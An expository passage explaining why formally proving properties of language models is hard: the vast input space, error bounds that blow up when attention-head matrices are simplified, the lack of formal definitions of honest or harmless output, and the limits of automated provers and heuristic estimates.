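It is impossible to check a language model on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Checking a small region around a known input is less useful for text than for images, because a slightly altered token vector usually corresponds to no token, and a paraphrase can be far from the original.

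A proof that covers many prompts at once has to bound the errors in its simplified account of the model. Gross and colleagues found this difficult even for one attention head. The matrix that determines where the head attends is very close to a simple one, and they could bound the difference by working with the whole matrix. But when they simplified each of the matrices that are multiplied to form it, and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proved accuracy worthless.

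This problem gets worse as models get larger. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each raise or lower a logit by 0.01. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 1. If an analyst cannot show that the signs vary, the proof must allow for a total of 100, which is far larger than most differences between logits. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. Their models also lacked MLPs and normalisation, which a proof about a language model would have to handle.

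Another obstacle to proof is specifying the property to be proved. "The largest of four numbers" and "exits without crashing" have exact definitions, but there is no agreed formal definition of an honest or harmless answer. A proof about next-token accuracy would also need a precisely defined distribution of text.

The software proofs of late 2026 greatly reduce the labour of writing long proofs and may make longer arguments about networks practical, but they do not supply the missing reasons why a network's properties hold. A program is often memory-safe because a programmer put a check before each access, and a prover can build on that check. If a network's errors cancel for no describable reason, a prover may have to rely almost entirely on an enormous calculation. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers, though improving quickly, remain limited for state-of-the-art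 models.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically. These estimates might scale further, but they could fail on an unusual input that makes the errors add up, including one designed by an attacker.
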